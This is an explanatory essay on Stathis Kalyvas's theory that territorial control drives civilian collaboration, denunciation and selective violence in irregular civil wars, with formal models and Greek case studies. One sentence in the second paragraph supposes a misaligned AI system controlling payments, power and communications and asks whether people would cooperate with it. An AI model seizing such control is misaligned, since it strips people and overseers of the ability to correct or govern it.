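# Territorial control and civilian collaboration in civil wars

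## Control, collaboration and support in a war without front lines

A civil war is an armed conflict inside a recognised state between parties that were subject to the same authority when the fighting began. Kalyvas (2006), in *Concepts*, uses roughly this definition. It doesn't specify a cause or aim, so it covers most revolutions and anticolonial uprisings, as well as resistance to foreign occupiers. People who live where such a war is fought have to deal with armed strangers. Soldiers want to know who came through the village last night, and guerrillas want food, taxes or a place to sleep. Each household has to decide what to give them, and people can be killed if they choose wrongly.

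In his 2006 book *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, Stathis Kalyvas, a political scientist then at Yale University, argued that once a war is under way, most civilians cooperate with whichever armed group controls the place where they live. He thought they do so mainly to stay safe, rather than because they believe in the group's cause. Other researchers have since tested the claim on wars from Vietnam to Colombia, and the evidence supports it better in some places than in others. The same question arises about whether people would cooperate with a misaligned AI system, one pursuing goals its makers never intended and would reject, if it ran the payments, power and communications they relied on.

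### Ground that two sides rule at once

Kalyvas's theory concerns irregular war, one of three types of civil war. In *International System and Technologies of Rebellion*, Kalyvas and Balcells (2010) sort civil wars by how well armed each side is at the outset. Where rebels can match the state's artillery and armour, the result is a conventional war of trenches and sieges, as in Spain in the 1930s or Bosnia in the 1990s. Where both sides are poorly armed, militias fight each other amid the collapse of the state. In an irregular war, the incumbent (the government or occupying power) is much better armed and could crush any open challenge, so the insurgents avoid battle and operate in small, lightly armed bands, mostly in the countryside. By Kalyvas and Balcells's count, 54% of the civil wars fought between 1944 and 2004 were irregular, but the share fell from 66% during the Cold War to 26%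 after 1991.

An irregular war has no front line, and control looks more fragmented the more closely it is mapped. *A Theory of Irregular War I* (Kalyvas, 2006) cites a description of northern Morazán in El Salvador, where villages belonged to the government, the guerrillas, both or neither. The incumbent controls an area if the government's troops and officials can move about safely day and night. Insurgents control it if they keep them out around the clock, so that the state can neither collect taxes nor draft young men. Other places fall between these two cases, such as the villages of the German-occupied Soviet Union where a garrison ruled in name and partisans came at night to take reprisals.

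Kalyvas has a pair of terms for this. Sovereignty is segmented when each side fully rules its own part of the country, and fragmented when both exercise limited rule over the same part. The difference matters enormously to the person living there. Under segmented sovereignty a villager faces one set of orders, however harsh. Under fragmented sovereignty, obeying the orders that arrive in the morning may be a crime by midnight. (Kalyvas later splits the territory more finely, into five zones.)

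### Telling friend from enemy

Insurgents who cannot win a battle hide among civilians. This creates what Kalyvas calls the identification problem, in which neither side can reliably tell who is working for the other. An American officer on patrol in an Afghan village told his men, "Two out of 10 people here hate you and want to kill you," and they had to work out which two.

The problem is worst for incumbents, whose soldiers wear uniforms. The CIA estimated that of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968, fewer than 1% made contact with the insurgents. In 1993 Britain's domestic intelligence service revealed that it spent 44% of its budget on the Irish Republican Army, which had around six hundred fighters.

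Insurgents have the problem too, because the people they hide among can give them away. Guerrilla memoirs are full of worry about leaks, which seems to have been justified. Between 1942 and 1944, the French Resistance lost more people to betrayal from within its own ranks than to German action. By 1983, Afghanistan's Communist government had 1,300 agents inside insurgent units.

Guerrillas are hard to identify because they can put down their guns and pass as farmers, and because neighbours who know who they are often keep quiet. The neighbours may be silent because they like the guerrillas or because they fear them. An officer cannot tell which, and the debate about popular support starts from this uncertainty.

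### What people do and what they believe

Almost all writers on these wars agree that insurgents need popular support and that incumbents cannot win without it. But "support" can mean an attitude, such as loyalty to a cause, or behaviour, such as handing over a sack of rice. Although the two usually go together in peacetime, people's behaviour in an irregular war often does not reflect their attitudes.

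Kalyvas takes his example from Stuart Herrington, an American officer who served in Vietnam and described what could easily happen to a rice farmer in the village of Hiep Hoa. At midnight the farmer sits under a banner at an antigovernment rally, playing the part of an outraged, exploited peasant in front of a Communist propaganda worker. The next morning he sends his children to the new government-built school, then walks to the village office and votes in a local election while the government's hamlet chief watches. The Vietcong, the Communist insurgents in South Vietnam, report that 90% of the villagers actively support the revolution. The village chief reports a turnout above 95%, with anti-Communist candidates winning almost every vote.

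Both reports could be accurate as counts, but they count people doing what was expected of them while somebody watched. The farmer might be a convinced Communist who votes for cover, or he might detest the Communists and attend the rally out of fear. He might simply want everyone to go away and let him grow rice. He would have acted the same way on those two days in each case, so we can't tell from his actions which is true. Social scientists call this observational equivalence, meaning that one act fits several motives equally well.

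Observers can interpret civilian collaboration to suit their own sympathies. In the American debate over Vietnam, Vietcong sympathizers took villagers' help to the insurgents as proof of belief and villagers' help to the South Vietnamese government as proof of coercion. Supporters of the government drew the opposite conclusions from the same sort of evidence.

Records occasionally provide other evidence of attitudes. In December 1943 the Vichy authorities in France opened 4,352 letters from the Montpellier region that mentioned acts the regime classed as terrorism. Contrary to what observers of occupied France had assumed, 3,976 were hostile to the Resistance and only 142 were sympathetic. Even this evidence is weaker than it looks, because anyone who suspected that the censor read the post had the same reason to hide their views as the farmer in Hiep Hoa.

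People also often infer from a rebellion that the population must have been deeply aggrieved. Kalyvas responds by comparing Mozambique and Tanzania, where both governments pushed peasants into new planned villages that the peasants hated. In Mozambique, thousands joined RENAMO, an insurgent group with South African funding, but only after it had established local military control and shut the army out. In Tanzania, no armed group challenged the state, and the same resentment produced no insurgency. The two countries differ in too many ways for this comparison to measure how much grievance matters, but it does show that grievance can be widespread without producing an insurgency.

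Kalyvas therefore studies behaviour rather than attitudes. He assumes that a small minority is strongly committed and that most people have weak preferences, which give way when survival is at stake. His evidence that the committed minority is small is decent but uneven. One survey of the literature arrived at a "five percent rule" for active supporters, and a study of seven insurgencies between 1940 and 1962 found that strong supporters of both sides together averaged 7%. Yet in the parts of El Salvador that the political scientist Elisabeth Wood studied, about a third of the peasants who had stayed supported the insurgents, which is a large share to treat as an exception. Researchers in El Salvador and Sierra Leone have directly studied why people join or help an armed group at real risk to themselves.

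### Collaboration, defection and denunciation

"Collaboration" here means any act by a civilian that helps an armed actor, whatever the motive, from paying a tax to informing on a neighbour. It does not imply treason, as it does in ordinary English. Armed groups would like everyone's complete and exclusive help. In practice, Kalyvas writes, they seek active help from a few people and passive but exclusive help from the rest, and at a minimum they want people not to betray them. They prefer a villager who helps them only a little, but doesn't help the enemy, to one who hedges by helping both sides.

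Defection means collaborating with the rival of whichever side controls the area. Kalyvas does not count milder disobedience, such as dodging taxes, shirking or running away, as defection in this strict sense, although armed groups often treat it as such. Defectors can switch sides openly, as when a whole village sets up a militia for the other army, or they can inform. Informing is usually secret and solitary, and its effect hardly depends on the number of informers. The Vietcong, for example, were content with one or two hidden collaborators in a government-held hamlet. A Nicaraguan army officer said that "what kills directly is the tongue," by which he meant that people's silence let patrols walk into ambushes.

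Denunciation means naming a neighbour to an armed actor as a defector. It is the most common answer to the identification problem, since paid informers are expensive, hard to recruit in contested countryside and easy to spot there. Relying on denunciation gives villagers a say in who is killed, which is dangerous because accusations can be false. People are tempted to use them to settle private quarrels, and armed groups cannot check every accusation they hear.

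How the group uses its information determines whether its violence is selective or indiscriminate. Selective violence targets individuals for what the killers believe they have done, even if that belief is wrong because it rests on a malicious denunciation. It can also be widespread. By one estimate, the Vietcong assassinated as many as 50,000 people in this way over a decade and a half. Indiscriminate violence targets people because of where they live or which group they belong to. The German command in occupied Greece, for example, announced that if the guilty could not be found, it would treat others as "co-responsible".

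*Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas 2012) compares selective violence to law enforcement. If a group punishes particular acts, people can stay safe by avoiding them. Shelling a whole village removes that option, because it endangers villagers who obeyed as much as those who informed. If the other side can offer protection, villagers then have reason to defect. Kalyvas concludes that indiscriminate violence tends to backfire in civil wars. In the 2006 book he called this a conjecture, and he conceded that controlled comparisons were lacking and that a few detailed studies had found such violence more effective than people generally thought.

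All of this applies only if at least one side wants to govern the people it threatens. A group that aims to exterminate or expel them does not need their cooperation. To tell the two cases apart, Kalyvas suggests asking whether the targets can save themselves by surrendering.

### Hearts and minds, and the reversal

Kalyvas argued against the view usually called "hearts and minds". Small Wars Journal traces the phrase to General Sir Gerald Templer, who led the British campaign against Communist insurgents in Malaya in the 1950s and said that the answer lay in hearts and minds, not in sending more soldiers into the jungle. The writings of two counterinsurgents, Robert Thompson of Britain and David Galula of France, brought the idea into American thinking. CIPS's *Reassessing the ‘Hearts and Minds’ Model of Counter-Insurgency* (2012) notes that Canadian troops took the idea to Kandahar in 2006,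 where they promised to combine minimum force with development aid.

In outline, this account holds that support decides who gains control. When a government neglects or abuses people, they withdraw their loyalty, feed and hide the insurgents, and tell the army nothing. This help allows the insurgents to take over the area. To get it back, the government must deal with the grievances, for example through land reform, schools or elections. People will then give it information again, and it will regain the territory.

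The view that popular support matters has some merit. One historian of the Russian Civil War argued that an army of 100,000 could never have taken a territory of 40 million people in three months unless those people had thoroughly resented their previous rulers. It is less clear that the famous counterinsurgency campaigns were won by treating civilians well. Hazelton's *The Hearts and Minds fallacy* re-examined Malaya, Dhofar in Oman and El Salvador and found little or no reform, government violence against civilians and a lack of popular support for the government. Even the classic authors may have been less soft than their reputation suggests. *Field Manual 3-24 and the heritage of counterinsurgency theory* contrasts Galula and Thompson, who sought practical control, with the later US Army manual, which made legitimacy the goal.

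Kalyvas reverses the direction of causation, proposing that the more control an armed actor has over an area, the more civilians there will collaborate with it and the fewer will defect. If insurgents take a village, whether because they are popular or because they are well armed, collaboration with them rises. If the army then drives them out by force and stays, collaboration with the army rises, even among villagers who liked the insurgents better, and their preferences may also shift if the army stays long enough. Kalyvas expects prewar preferences and military strength together to shape who controls what early on, but he expects control to matter more and preferences less as the war continues.

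Both accounts predict that control and allegiance will go together. In April 1964 the American journalist Walter Lippmann wrote that the South Vietnamese government had the allegiance of probably no more than 30% of the people and controlled not much more than a quarter of the country. Kalyvas thinks the two figures are close because control produced the allegiance, but the same evidence fits the hearts-and-minds view that allegiance produced the control. This is the problem of endogeneity, in which a supposed cause may be a product of its supposed effect, or both may result from something else.

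Kalyvas's best reply in the book is Nicaragua, where the Sandinistas were first insurgents and then the government. In the 1970s they had support in the mountains, while the government held the towns. After they took power, they held the towns, and the contras, the insurgents who now fought them, held the mountains. Many of the mountain districts that had backed the Sandinistas now backed the contras. That looks very much like people supporting whoever controlled their area. But mountain farmers may have disliked whoever governed them from town, or the Sandinistas may have given them new reasons for complaint once in office. Separating these explanations would require evidence from places where control changed hands for reasons unrelated to residents' views.

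## Kalyvas's model: how control produces collaboration

Governments fighting insurgents have sometimes moved people into territory they control instead of extending control to where people live. During the Vietnam War, the American and South Vietnamese authorities forced many villagers into refugee camps on government-held land. Surveys of these refugees, which *A Theory of Irregular War I* draws on, found that many resented the move so much that they began to sympathise with the Vietcong. Some Vietcong organisers also came into the camps with them. But the camps never became a security problem. Most refugees cooperated with the authorities, and the Vietcong considered the camps enough of a threat that they bombed some of them.

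The refugees are better evidence than Lippmann's matching figures for allegiance and territory, because the authorities changed who controlled them without regard to their views, and their opinions and behaviour then moved in opposite directions. But refugees surrounded by soldiers had few chances to help the Vietcong even if they wanted to, so this isn't a clean experiment. Kalyvas would probably reply that removing those chances is a large part of what control does. He describes seven ways control leads people to collaborate.

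### Seven paths from control to collaboration

The most obvious way control produces collaboration is coercion. An armed group that holds a place can find its opponents there. They then flee, die or change sides, and everyone else learns how disobedience is punished. In Colombia in the 1940s, armed bands from the Liberal Party took over areas with Conservative villages and made them "convert". The most active Conservatives fled or died, and the other villagers became Liberals. Conservatives did the same to Liberal villages in the areas they controlled.

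Control also shields people from the other side. Someone willing to work for the army will hesitate if guerrillas can reach the house that night. The Germans complained of this problem in reports from occupied Ukraine during the Second World War. Partisans could take revenge on anyone who helped the Germans, because no garrison was nearby. Occasional patrols offered little protection, and some villages had not yet seen a German soldier.

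After years of control, helping the ruling group may no longer feel like a choice. Kalyvas calls this "mechanical ascription", a phrase he takes from the anthropologist Joseba Zulaika, who studied the Basque village of Itziar. Young men there could in theory have fought for either side in the Spanish Civil War, but all except a few politically sophisticated ones obeyed the official army's orders. Families then tend to support whichever side their sons are fighting for, so each recruit brings in other supporters.

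People also prefer to back the winner, and whoever controls the village tends to look like the winner, especially when little outside news arrives. Kalyvas calls this the credibility of rule. Russian peasants were more willing to work with the German occupiers while the Germans seemed to be beating the partisans. As German prospects worsened, many changed sides, and by 1944 between 10% and 20% of the partisans were former collaborators.

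Providing benefits, which is central to the hearts-and-minds approach, also depends on control. A group can give people land or lower rents only if it can stop its rival from reversing the change. In South Vietnam, landlords collected less rent where the Vietcong had more control, and peasants near main roads and military posts paid much more. The Vietcong carried out land reform where they had control, rather than where landlords exploited peasants most. If they had won territory by promising land to the most exploited peasants, we would expect land reform to have followed exploitation instead.

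Monitoring is possibly the most useful of the seven mechanisms to a ruler. A secure administration can register every inhabitant, keep lists and notice strangers. The only districts in occupied China where the Japanese could detect resistance groups early enough to break them up were those the Chinese Communists themselves classed as "enemy-occupied" or "weak guerrilla areas".

Finally, control has by-products that reinforce it. A place gets a reputation for loyalty to whichever side holds it, and the other side punishes its residents for that. On the Philippine island of Leyte, the Japanese garrisoned the town of Tacloban, so many guerrillas assumed that its residents were pro-Japanese and threatened to kill any they caught. The residents came to fear and dislike the guerrillas, whatever they had thought of them before.

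Such accidents of location can have lasting effects. One town in northern Spain was politically divided before the civil war and then fell into the Nationalist zone. The town lost its Republican leaders within days, and the Nationalist army drafted young men from families on both sides. The number of people who failed to perform their Easter duties, a rough sign of opposition to the Nationalists, fell from 302 in 1936 to 58 in 1937. Much of that drop must have been due to fear, but Carmelo Lisón-Tolosana, who studied the town, found that the next generation was united and Nationalist.

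Only coercion works directly through violence, although Kalyvas thinks that violence makes the other six paths possible. The paths should also differ in how long their effects last after the soldiers leave. Someone who obeys out of fear may stop once they are gone, whereas the Spanish town had acquired a new identity, which may last longer. Kalyvas calls the evidence anecdotal. It shows that each path has operated somewhere, but not how much each contributes.

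### The five zones

Full control takes more soldiers than most armies can spare. In one part of the occupied Soviet Union, the Germans had fewer than 1,700 men for security duties in an area of 43,000 square miles that contained more than 1,500 villages and collective farms. Only 300 of those men were actively fighting the partisans. Armed groups therefore control many places only partly, and Kalyvas argues that they use violence to make up for the soldiers they lack.

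Kalyvas divides territory into five zones. The incumbent has full control in zone 1, and the insurgents have full control in zone 5. In zone 2 the incumbent is dominant but the insurgents can still get in, and zone 4 is the reverse. In zone 3 the two sides are equally strong. He predicts the level of defection, denunciation and killing in each zone.

| Zone | Defection | Denunciation | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|
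| 1: full incumbent control | Almost none | Safe, but usually false and soon ignored | None by the incumbent; any by insurgents is indiscriminate |
| 2: incumbent dominant | Some, by committed people | To the incumbent | Selective, by the incumbent; any by insurgents is mostly indiscriminate |
| 3: parity | A lot, towards both sides | Almost none | Little selective killing by either side |
| 4: insurgents dominant | Some, by committed people | To the insurgents | Selective, by the insurgents; any by the incumbent is mostly indiscriminate |
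| 5: full insurgent control | Almost none | Safe, but usually false and soon ignored | None by the insurgents; any by the incumbent is indiscriminate |

The predictions are about killing in particular. A group with full control may still imprison people, or punish ordinary criminals.

Kalyvas expects the most contested villages, those in zone 3, to be fairly peaceful for civilians. This is surprising because both armed groups have strong reasons to kill defectors there, since so many people are helping the other side. These villages are also the nearest thing an irregular war has to a front line, which is where violence is concentrated in a conventional war. The philosopher Hannah Arendt associated violence with places where power is in jeopardy, which also suggests that these villages should suffer most. Kalyvas's explanation depends on whether villagers choose to help the rival and whether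 they choose to name neighbours who do.

### Whether to defect

Imagine a villager who lives under the incumbent and is thinking of secretly helping the insurgents. The gain from doing so, *i*, could be money, a promise of land or the satisfaction of serving a cause. The cost of being caught, *u*, could be prison, torture or death. If *p* is the chance of being caught, staying loyal is the safer choice when

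*pu* > (1 − *p*)*i*

The left side is the expected loss from getting caught, and the right side is the expected gain from getting away with it. Rearranging shows that the villager stays loyal if *p* is above the threshold *i*/(*u* + *i*).

Suppose *u* is 100 and *i* is 20. The threshold is then 20/120, or 1/6. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the expected loss is 10 and the expected gain is 18, so the villager defects. If the chance is 25%, the expected loss is 25 and the expected gain is 15, so the villager stays loyal.

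The same formula shows why more people defect as control weakens. Suppose the incumbent catches 50% of defectors in zone 1, 25% in zone 2 and 10% in zone 3. Our villager defects only in zone 3. A more committed neighbour who values defection at 50 has a threshold of 1/3, and so also defects in zone 2. In zone 1, only someone who values defection at more than 100, and so puts the cause above their own life, would defect. This matches Kalyvas's expectation that only martyrs defect under full control.

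The gain from collaborating can also vary by zone. Armed groups offer more for help where their control is weak, but they are also less able to deliver it there. Kalyvas thinks the risk of being caught matters more to most people. That risk depends partly on what soldiers and officials see for themselves and partly on whether a neighbour informs on them.

### Whether to denounce

Suppose two neighbours, A and B, are on opposite sides. A can inform the incumbent, and B can inform the insurgents. If A denounces B and the incumbent kills B, A gains *x*. A's motive, whether political conviction or spite, doesn't affect the model. In Norway during the Second World War, the Germans burned the village of Telavaag and deported all its men after a woman told them that British agents passed through it. Her information was true. She was angry because she had not received her share of the coffee and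 other goods that the agents brought.

The danger to A comes from B's family. Most people are unwilling to kill anyone themselves, but the family can report A to the insurgents, which Kalyvas calls counterdenunciation. They can often guess whom to report, because it is hard to keep a secret in a village. Let *q* be the chance of deadly retaliation, and *y* the cost to A of dying. A denounces B only if

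*x* > *qy*

Kalyvas runs a simulation in which A gains *x* = 33 from denouncing and loses *y* = 100 if retaliation follows, so A denounces only if the chance of retaliation is below 0.33. If the chance is 0.1, the expected loss from retaliation is 10, which leaves A a net gain of 23, and A denounces. If it is 0.5, the expected loss is 50, so A would lose 17 on average and stays silent.

B makes the same calculation with a different *q*. Although Kalyvas presents this as a game between the two, neither needs to guess what the other will do. If B denounces A, A is in the same danger whether or not A has denounced B. The chance that the incumbent acts on A's information also doesn't affect A's decision, because B's family has nothing to avenge if B survives.

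Denunciation depends on who can protect whom. In zones 1 and 2, the insurgents can rarely reach A, so A's *q* is low and A can safely denounce B. But if B denounced A, A's family could easily report B to the incumbent, so B faces a high *q* and stays silent. In zones 4 and 5, the positions are reversed. At parity, each armed group is strong enough to kill its enemies but too weak to protect its supporters. Both neighbours face a high *q*, so neither denounces the other. Kalyvas compares this to the "mutually assured destruction" of nuclear rivals.

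People felt this kind of fear in Hiep Hoa, the Vietnamese village where the rice farmer attended one side's rally and voted in the other's election. Most villagers knew which families belonged to the revolution. But almost every hamlet in Vietnam had a secret informant who would tell the Vietcong if a farmer even warned the Americans about a booby trap. The villagers' first rule was never to tell the government what the Communists were doing.

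The quiet at parity depends on an assumption Kalyvas states in a footnote, that when control is evenly split, the expected loss from retaliation is greater than the gain from denouncing. With his numbers, *q* has to be above 0.33 at parity. If it were 0.3, each neighbour would expect to gain 3 by denouncing and both would do it, so zone 3 could be the most violent zone. Stronger hatred would have the same effect. If *x* were 60, A would denounce even with a 50% chance of retaliation. Whether contested villages are peaceful therefore depends on how dangerous it is to denounce and how much neighbours want each other dead, which are empirical questions.

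### What the armed group does with the names

The armed group must also decide whether to kill defectors. Killing one removes that person and, more importantly, frightens others, but it can also drive people to the rival if they think the group kills carelessly.

In zone 1, the incumbent has little reason to act on accusations. The insurgents are absent, so hardly anyone can be working for them and most accusations must be false. Once people see that the incumbent ignores accusations, they should stop making them. Zone 2 has both real defectors and neighbours who feel safe enough to name them, so selective killing by the incumbent is likely there. The same reasoning applies to the insurgents in zone 4.

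At parity, many civilians defect, but the incumbent does not have their names. It could shell the village, but the survivors could then side with the insurgents, who are already there. In zones 4 and 5, the incumbent also lacks names but has less cooperation to lose, so any violence it uses there is likely to be indiscriminate. Researchers have since tested these predictions, most fully in Greece and Vietnam.

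This process can work even when the people named as informers have not informed. Peter Hart, a historian of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), studied its killings of supposed informers between 1916 and 1923 and concluded that very few of the victims had informed. According to a British intelligence report from 1921, the victim had informed in only one of the cases it covered. Yet the British considered the IRA's campaign against informers highly effective.

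Killing the wrong people could still frighten potential informers because informing is secret. Neighbours could not check whether a dead man was guilty, and if they believed the IRA had good local sources, they tended to assume he was. In the defection formula, people are deterred by how likely they think they are to be caught. But the killings still have to look selective. Kalyvas thinks local agents help with this because they can steer a group away from mistakes that everyone would recognise.

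### A simpler version with two thresholds

*Fearon–Kalyvas Model* (Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa, 2025) reduces the theory to one armed group and the civilians who may betray it. It leaves out the quarrelling neighbours and assumes that a group with more control is better at identifying defectors. A group with 30% control has a 30% chance of picking the right suspect and a 70% chance of picking an innocent person.

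A civilian who defects safely gains *r*, and a civilian the group kills loses 1. The group loses *s* if a defector gets away. If it kills an innocent person by mistake, it loses both *s*, because the real defector is still free, and *c*, because the killing turns people against it.

We can solve the model backwards, starting with the group's choice about a suspect. The group loses *s* if it lets the suspect go. If it kills the suspect, it loses *s* + *c* if it has the wrong person and nothing if it has the right one. The group kills if its expected loss from doing so, (1 − *a*)(*s* + *c*), is less than *s*, where *a* is its level of control. This holds when *a* is above *c*/(*s* + *c*).

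Civilians can anticipate this. If they expect the group to kill suspects, they defect only if (1 − *a*)*r* ≥ *a*, or equivalently *a* ≤ *r*/(1 + *r*).

Take *c* = 0.1, *s* = 0.5 and *r* = 1 as an example. The lower threshold is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, and the upper threshold is 0.5. There are then three possible outcomes:

- At 10% control, civilians defect and the group lets suspects go. Killing would cost it 0.54 on average, which is worse than the 0.5 it loses by doing nothing.
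- At 30% control, civilians defect and the group kills suspects. Killing now costs it 0.42 on average, and a civilian still expects to gain 0.4 by defecting.
- At 60% control, a civilian would expect to lose 0.2 by defecting and so stays loyal. The group would kill if it had to, but it doesn't have to.

Violence happens only at intermediate levels of control, and only if *c* is less than *s* times *r*. Otherwise, there is no level of control at which civilians would risk defecting and the group would also be willing to kill.

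Kikuta and colleagues say that this model reproduces Kalyvas's main result, and that adding a similar model for the rival group gives his five zones. This is true for some values but not for the ones above, with which the group kills when its control is between 17% and 50%, where it is the weaker side. If the rival faces the same costs and the two sides' shares of control add up to 100%, both kill at exact parity. Kalyvas predicts instead that the stronger side does the selective killing and that neither side does any at parity.

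The violence falls entirely above 50% control only if *c* is at least as large as *s*. With *c* = 0.6, *s* = 0.4 and *r* = 4, for example, the group kills between 60% and 80% control, which fits zones 2 and 4 much better. The two models therefore agree only if killing an innocent person does a group at least as much extra damage as letting a defector escape. Many armed groups seem to believe otherwise. Some Vietnamese insurgents had the slogan "Better to kill mistakenly than release mistakenly". The simpler model makes it easy to see why violence might peak at intermediate control, but gives less support to the claim that contested villages are peaceful.

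### What the model assumes

Both versions take the level of control as given and derive its effects. Kalyvas defends this by arguing that control depends mostly on military strength and terrain, and much less on what residents want. During the American Civil War, for example, people in Southern towns with Union garrisons hated the occupiers and were short of food and fuel. But they threatened the Union army less than anyone else in the occupied South, because armed resistance was not feasible with soldiers all around them.

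But armed groups sometimes settle control between themselves. In the Vietnamese village of Binh Nghia, which Kikuta and colleagues use as an example, a government militia ruled by day and the Vietcong collected taxes by night. Each side held back because the other could retaliate. A village like this might be quiet because the armed groups had reached an understanding, rather than because neighbours were afraid to denounce each other. Kikuta and colleagues build such bargaining into their model, and they argue that ignoring it leads researchers to overstate the effect of partial control on violence.

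The model also has only two armed groups. Many civil wars have more, but Kalyvas argues that usually only two compete in any one place. He treats the two groups as roughly comparable in power and organisation. In a 2012 review of later research, Kalyvas discusses work on the West Bank and Gaza by Ravi Bhavnani, Dan Miodownik and Hyun Jin Choi that challenges both simplifications. They found that Israel was more likely to use selective violence in areas that Palestinian factions largely controlled, where, according to the model, an incumbent should lack information. They argue that this was because Israel was far more powerful than its opponents, who were split between Fatah and Hamas.

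The assumption that information comes from civilians is weaker. The reasoning about parity works only if an armed group learns names from local people who fear retaliation. In the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja, Gonzalo Vargas found that right-wing paramilitaries killed selectively even in neighbourhoods that the guerrillas nearly controlled. They got most of their information from guerrillas who had switched sides, so they didn't need residents' help. They also killed for reasons unrelated to defection: to protect smuggling and extortion rackets and to enforce rules of behaviour. Kalyvas accepts that the model needs to accommodate such cases.

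The model assumes that most people put survival first, meaning that *u* is greater than *i*. The Spanish village of Valdemora, near the front early in the civil war, fits this assumption. When troops from either side demanded food, the mayor collected equal amounts from every family and sent it to them. Several people in the area refused such demands and died for it, and the villagers later thought those people had wasted their lives. However, people who care about survival can still misjudge their chances. Kalyvas acknowledges that psychologists have found that people are generally bad at estimating risk, although he thinks fear of death can make them more careful.

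He also assumes that people judge their safety by who controls the village now, and don't worry much about who might control it next year. This assumption matters a great deal for denunciation. Suppose that A lives in zone 2 and faces only a 10% chance of retaliation today, but there is a 40% chance of the insurgents taking over the village, after which retaliation would be 90% likely. The overall chance of retaliation rises to 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42. That is above the threshold of 0.33, so A doesn't denounce anyone, even though Kalyvas expects people in zone 2 to do so.

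Kalyvas answers that people usually expect a war to be short and judge the future by what they see around them. A former member of the Mau Mau, which rebelled against British rule in Kenya in the 1950s, recalled that most of them had expected the war to last a few months. This argument is reasonable for the beginning of a war but much less convincing for a village that has already changed hands several times.

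## Greece in the 1940s: village killings and private feuds

Manesi and Gerbesi are neighbouring villages on the edge of the plain of Argos, in southern Greece. Kalyvas describes how alike they were in the 1940s in the *Introduction* to his 2006 book. Most people in both were conservative and of Albanian descent, and lived off small family farms of about the same size. Villagers intermarried so often that the two villages shared many surnames. During the German occupation, men from both joined resistance organisations, and both villages suffered German reprisals.

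In August 1944, guerrillas massacred five families in Gerbesi, including old people and young children. Neighbours and even relatives of the victims had helped plan the massacre. The same guerrillas went to Manesi looking for victims, but the villagers there thwarted them.

The two villages had ethnicity, wealth and German brutality in common, so these can't explain why only one had a massacre. Territorial control probably can't explain it either, since the same guerrillas could reach both. The clearest difference is what the villagers did. Kalyvas's model allows for this because selective killing in it depends on local people as well as armed groups. But two villages picked for their contrasting fates can't show whether control usually predicts who gets killed. Kalyvas studied the whole surrounding region, the Argolid, to answer that question.

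### Reconstructing the war village by village

The Greek Civil War began in 1943, under German occupation, and continued until 1949. Communist-led guerrillas fought the Germans and their Greek allies, and later the Greek government.

In *Empirics II*, the chapter of his book that reports the results, Kalyvas explains that he set out to reconstruct what had happened in every locality in the Argolid. These included villages where nobody died, which people who write about violence tend to ignore. In *The Dynamics of Violence in Civil War*, his report on a later project, he puts the number of villages at about seventy.

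He had to work out who had controlled each village half a century earlier. *The Method Makes the Manuscript* (Clayton, Gissel and colleagues, 2011) describes how he placed each village in one of his five zones according to how freely each side's forces could move there. His main evidence came from regional court records and from Greek, British and German military records, which he checked against local histories and interviews with 215 people. Of these, 69 had belonged to left-wing organisations, 21 had links to the right, 121 had no apparent affiliation, and four had switched from left to right during the war. The tilt towards the left was useful because official records cover the authorities' movements much more fully than those of guerrillas in hiding.

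The interviews and records also showed that the guerrillas relied heavily on local people. A member of one rebel village committee said, "If arrests took place, this meant that we were the denouncers."

The results broadly supported the theory, which predicts that selective killing is most likely where one side dominates but its rival can still get in. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, a review of the book, mentions only a handful of cases that the theory predicted incorrectly. This is good evidence that the killing wasn't random and didn't simply follow political hatred. It is less direct evidence about collaboration, because Kalyvas could count the dead, but court files might not record a farmer who quietly gave the stronger side what it asked for.

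### Where the predictions failed

In some villages, the theory predicted killings that never happened. Kalyvas suggests that people who had not betrayed each other during one dangerous period then felt they owed each other the same loyalty, even when denouncing a neighbour would have been in their interest.

The denunciation formula from his model can show how this might work. Suppose a villager would gain 33 from an enemy's death and lose 100 by dying in retaliation, and the chance of retaliation is 20%. Denouncing is then worth 33 − (0.2 × 100) = 13, so the villager should do it. But if the enemy kept quiet about the villager's own family last year, the villager may feel guilt or shame at betraying him. If that guilt or shame subtracts another 15, the total falls to −2 and the villager stays silent.

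Elsewhere, people died where the theory predicted little or no violence, and Kalyvas thinks the desire for revenge may explain these deaths. He found that people mostly took revenge when retaliation was unlikely, so even very angry people seem to have considered their own safety. However, retaliation is least likely where one side has full control, and the model assumes that the group in control ignores most accusations there. If revenge killings happened in such places, some groups must have acted on grudges more readily than the model assumes.

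Kalyvas uses both explanations to account for villages that didn't fit, so the same villages can't also test the explanations. Both are still plausible, and he deserves credit for discussing the failures at length.

### A mixed region with fewer killings

In a later project, Kalyvas asked whether ethnic divisions make civil wars more violent. He compared the Argolid, which he treats as ethnically homogeneous, with Almopia, a region of northern Greece that resembled it in many respects but was ethnically diverse and polarised. Comparing an ethnic war with a revolutionary one wouldn't have settled the question, because the two would differ in too many other ways. He did interviews and archival research in Almopia in 2000 and 2001.

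Killing was considerably less widespread in Almopia. The ethnic groups there lived apart and disliked each other, but this didn't lead to mass violence. Kalyvas attributes the difference mainly to how the two sides fought, including their resources and how militarised the conflict became. The incumbents also moved people out of the mountains and settled them near well-defended towns. His model would predict fewer killings after such a move, because it takes people out of contested territory and puts them under one side's control.

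Ethnicity seems to have had little effect of its own. If anything, it deterred violence in contested areas. One guess is that a villager who denounced someone from the other group had to fear revenge from that whole community, not just from one family.

Kalyvas warns against generalising from these findings. With only two regions, it is hard to separate the effect of ethnicity from that of resources or resettlement. Still, Almopia is a useful counterexample to the idea that hostility between groups is enough to cause mass killing once war provides the opportunity.

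### Settling scores

An armed group that needs the names of its opponents has to get them from people who have enemies of their own. *The Ontology of “Political Violence”* (Kalyvas, 2003) collects examples of the results. In one, an anthropologist who studied a Greek village wrote that its people were always the victims of other people's struggles, but a few pages later she described a man who had joined the Communists to kill a rival heir to his father's property.

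During the Greek Civil War, Communist guerrillas executed the mother of the writer Nicholas Gage after a trial at which her neighbours testified against her. Gage's father and sister hardly blamed the guerrillas, whom they saw as something like a plague. "It was the villagers who devoured her," they used to say. In his book about her death, Gage tried to establish whether the villagers had used the guerrillas to get rid of her or the guerrillas had exploited the villagers' jealousies and fears for a political purpose.

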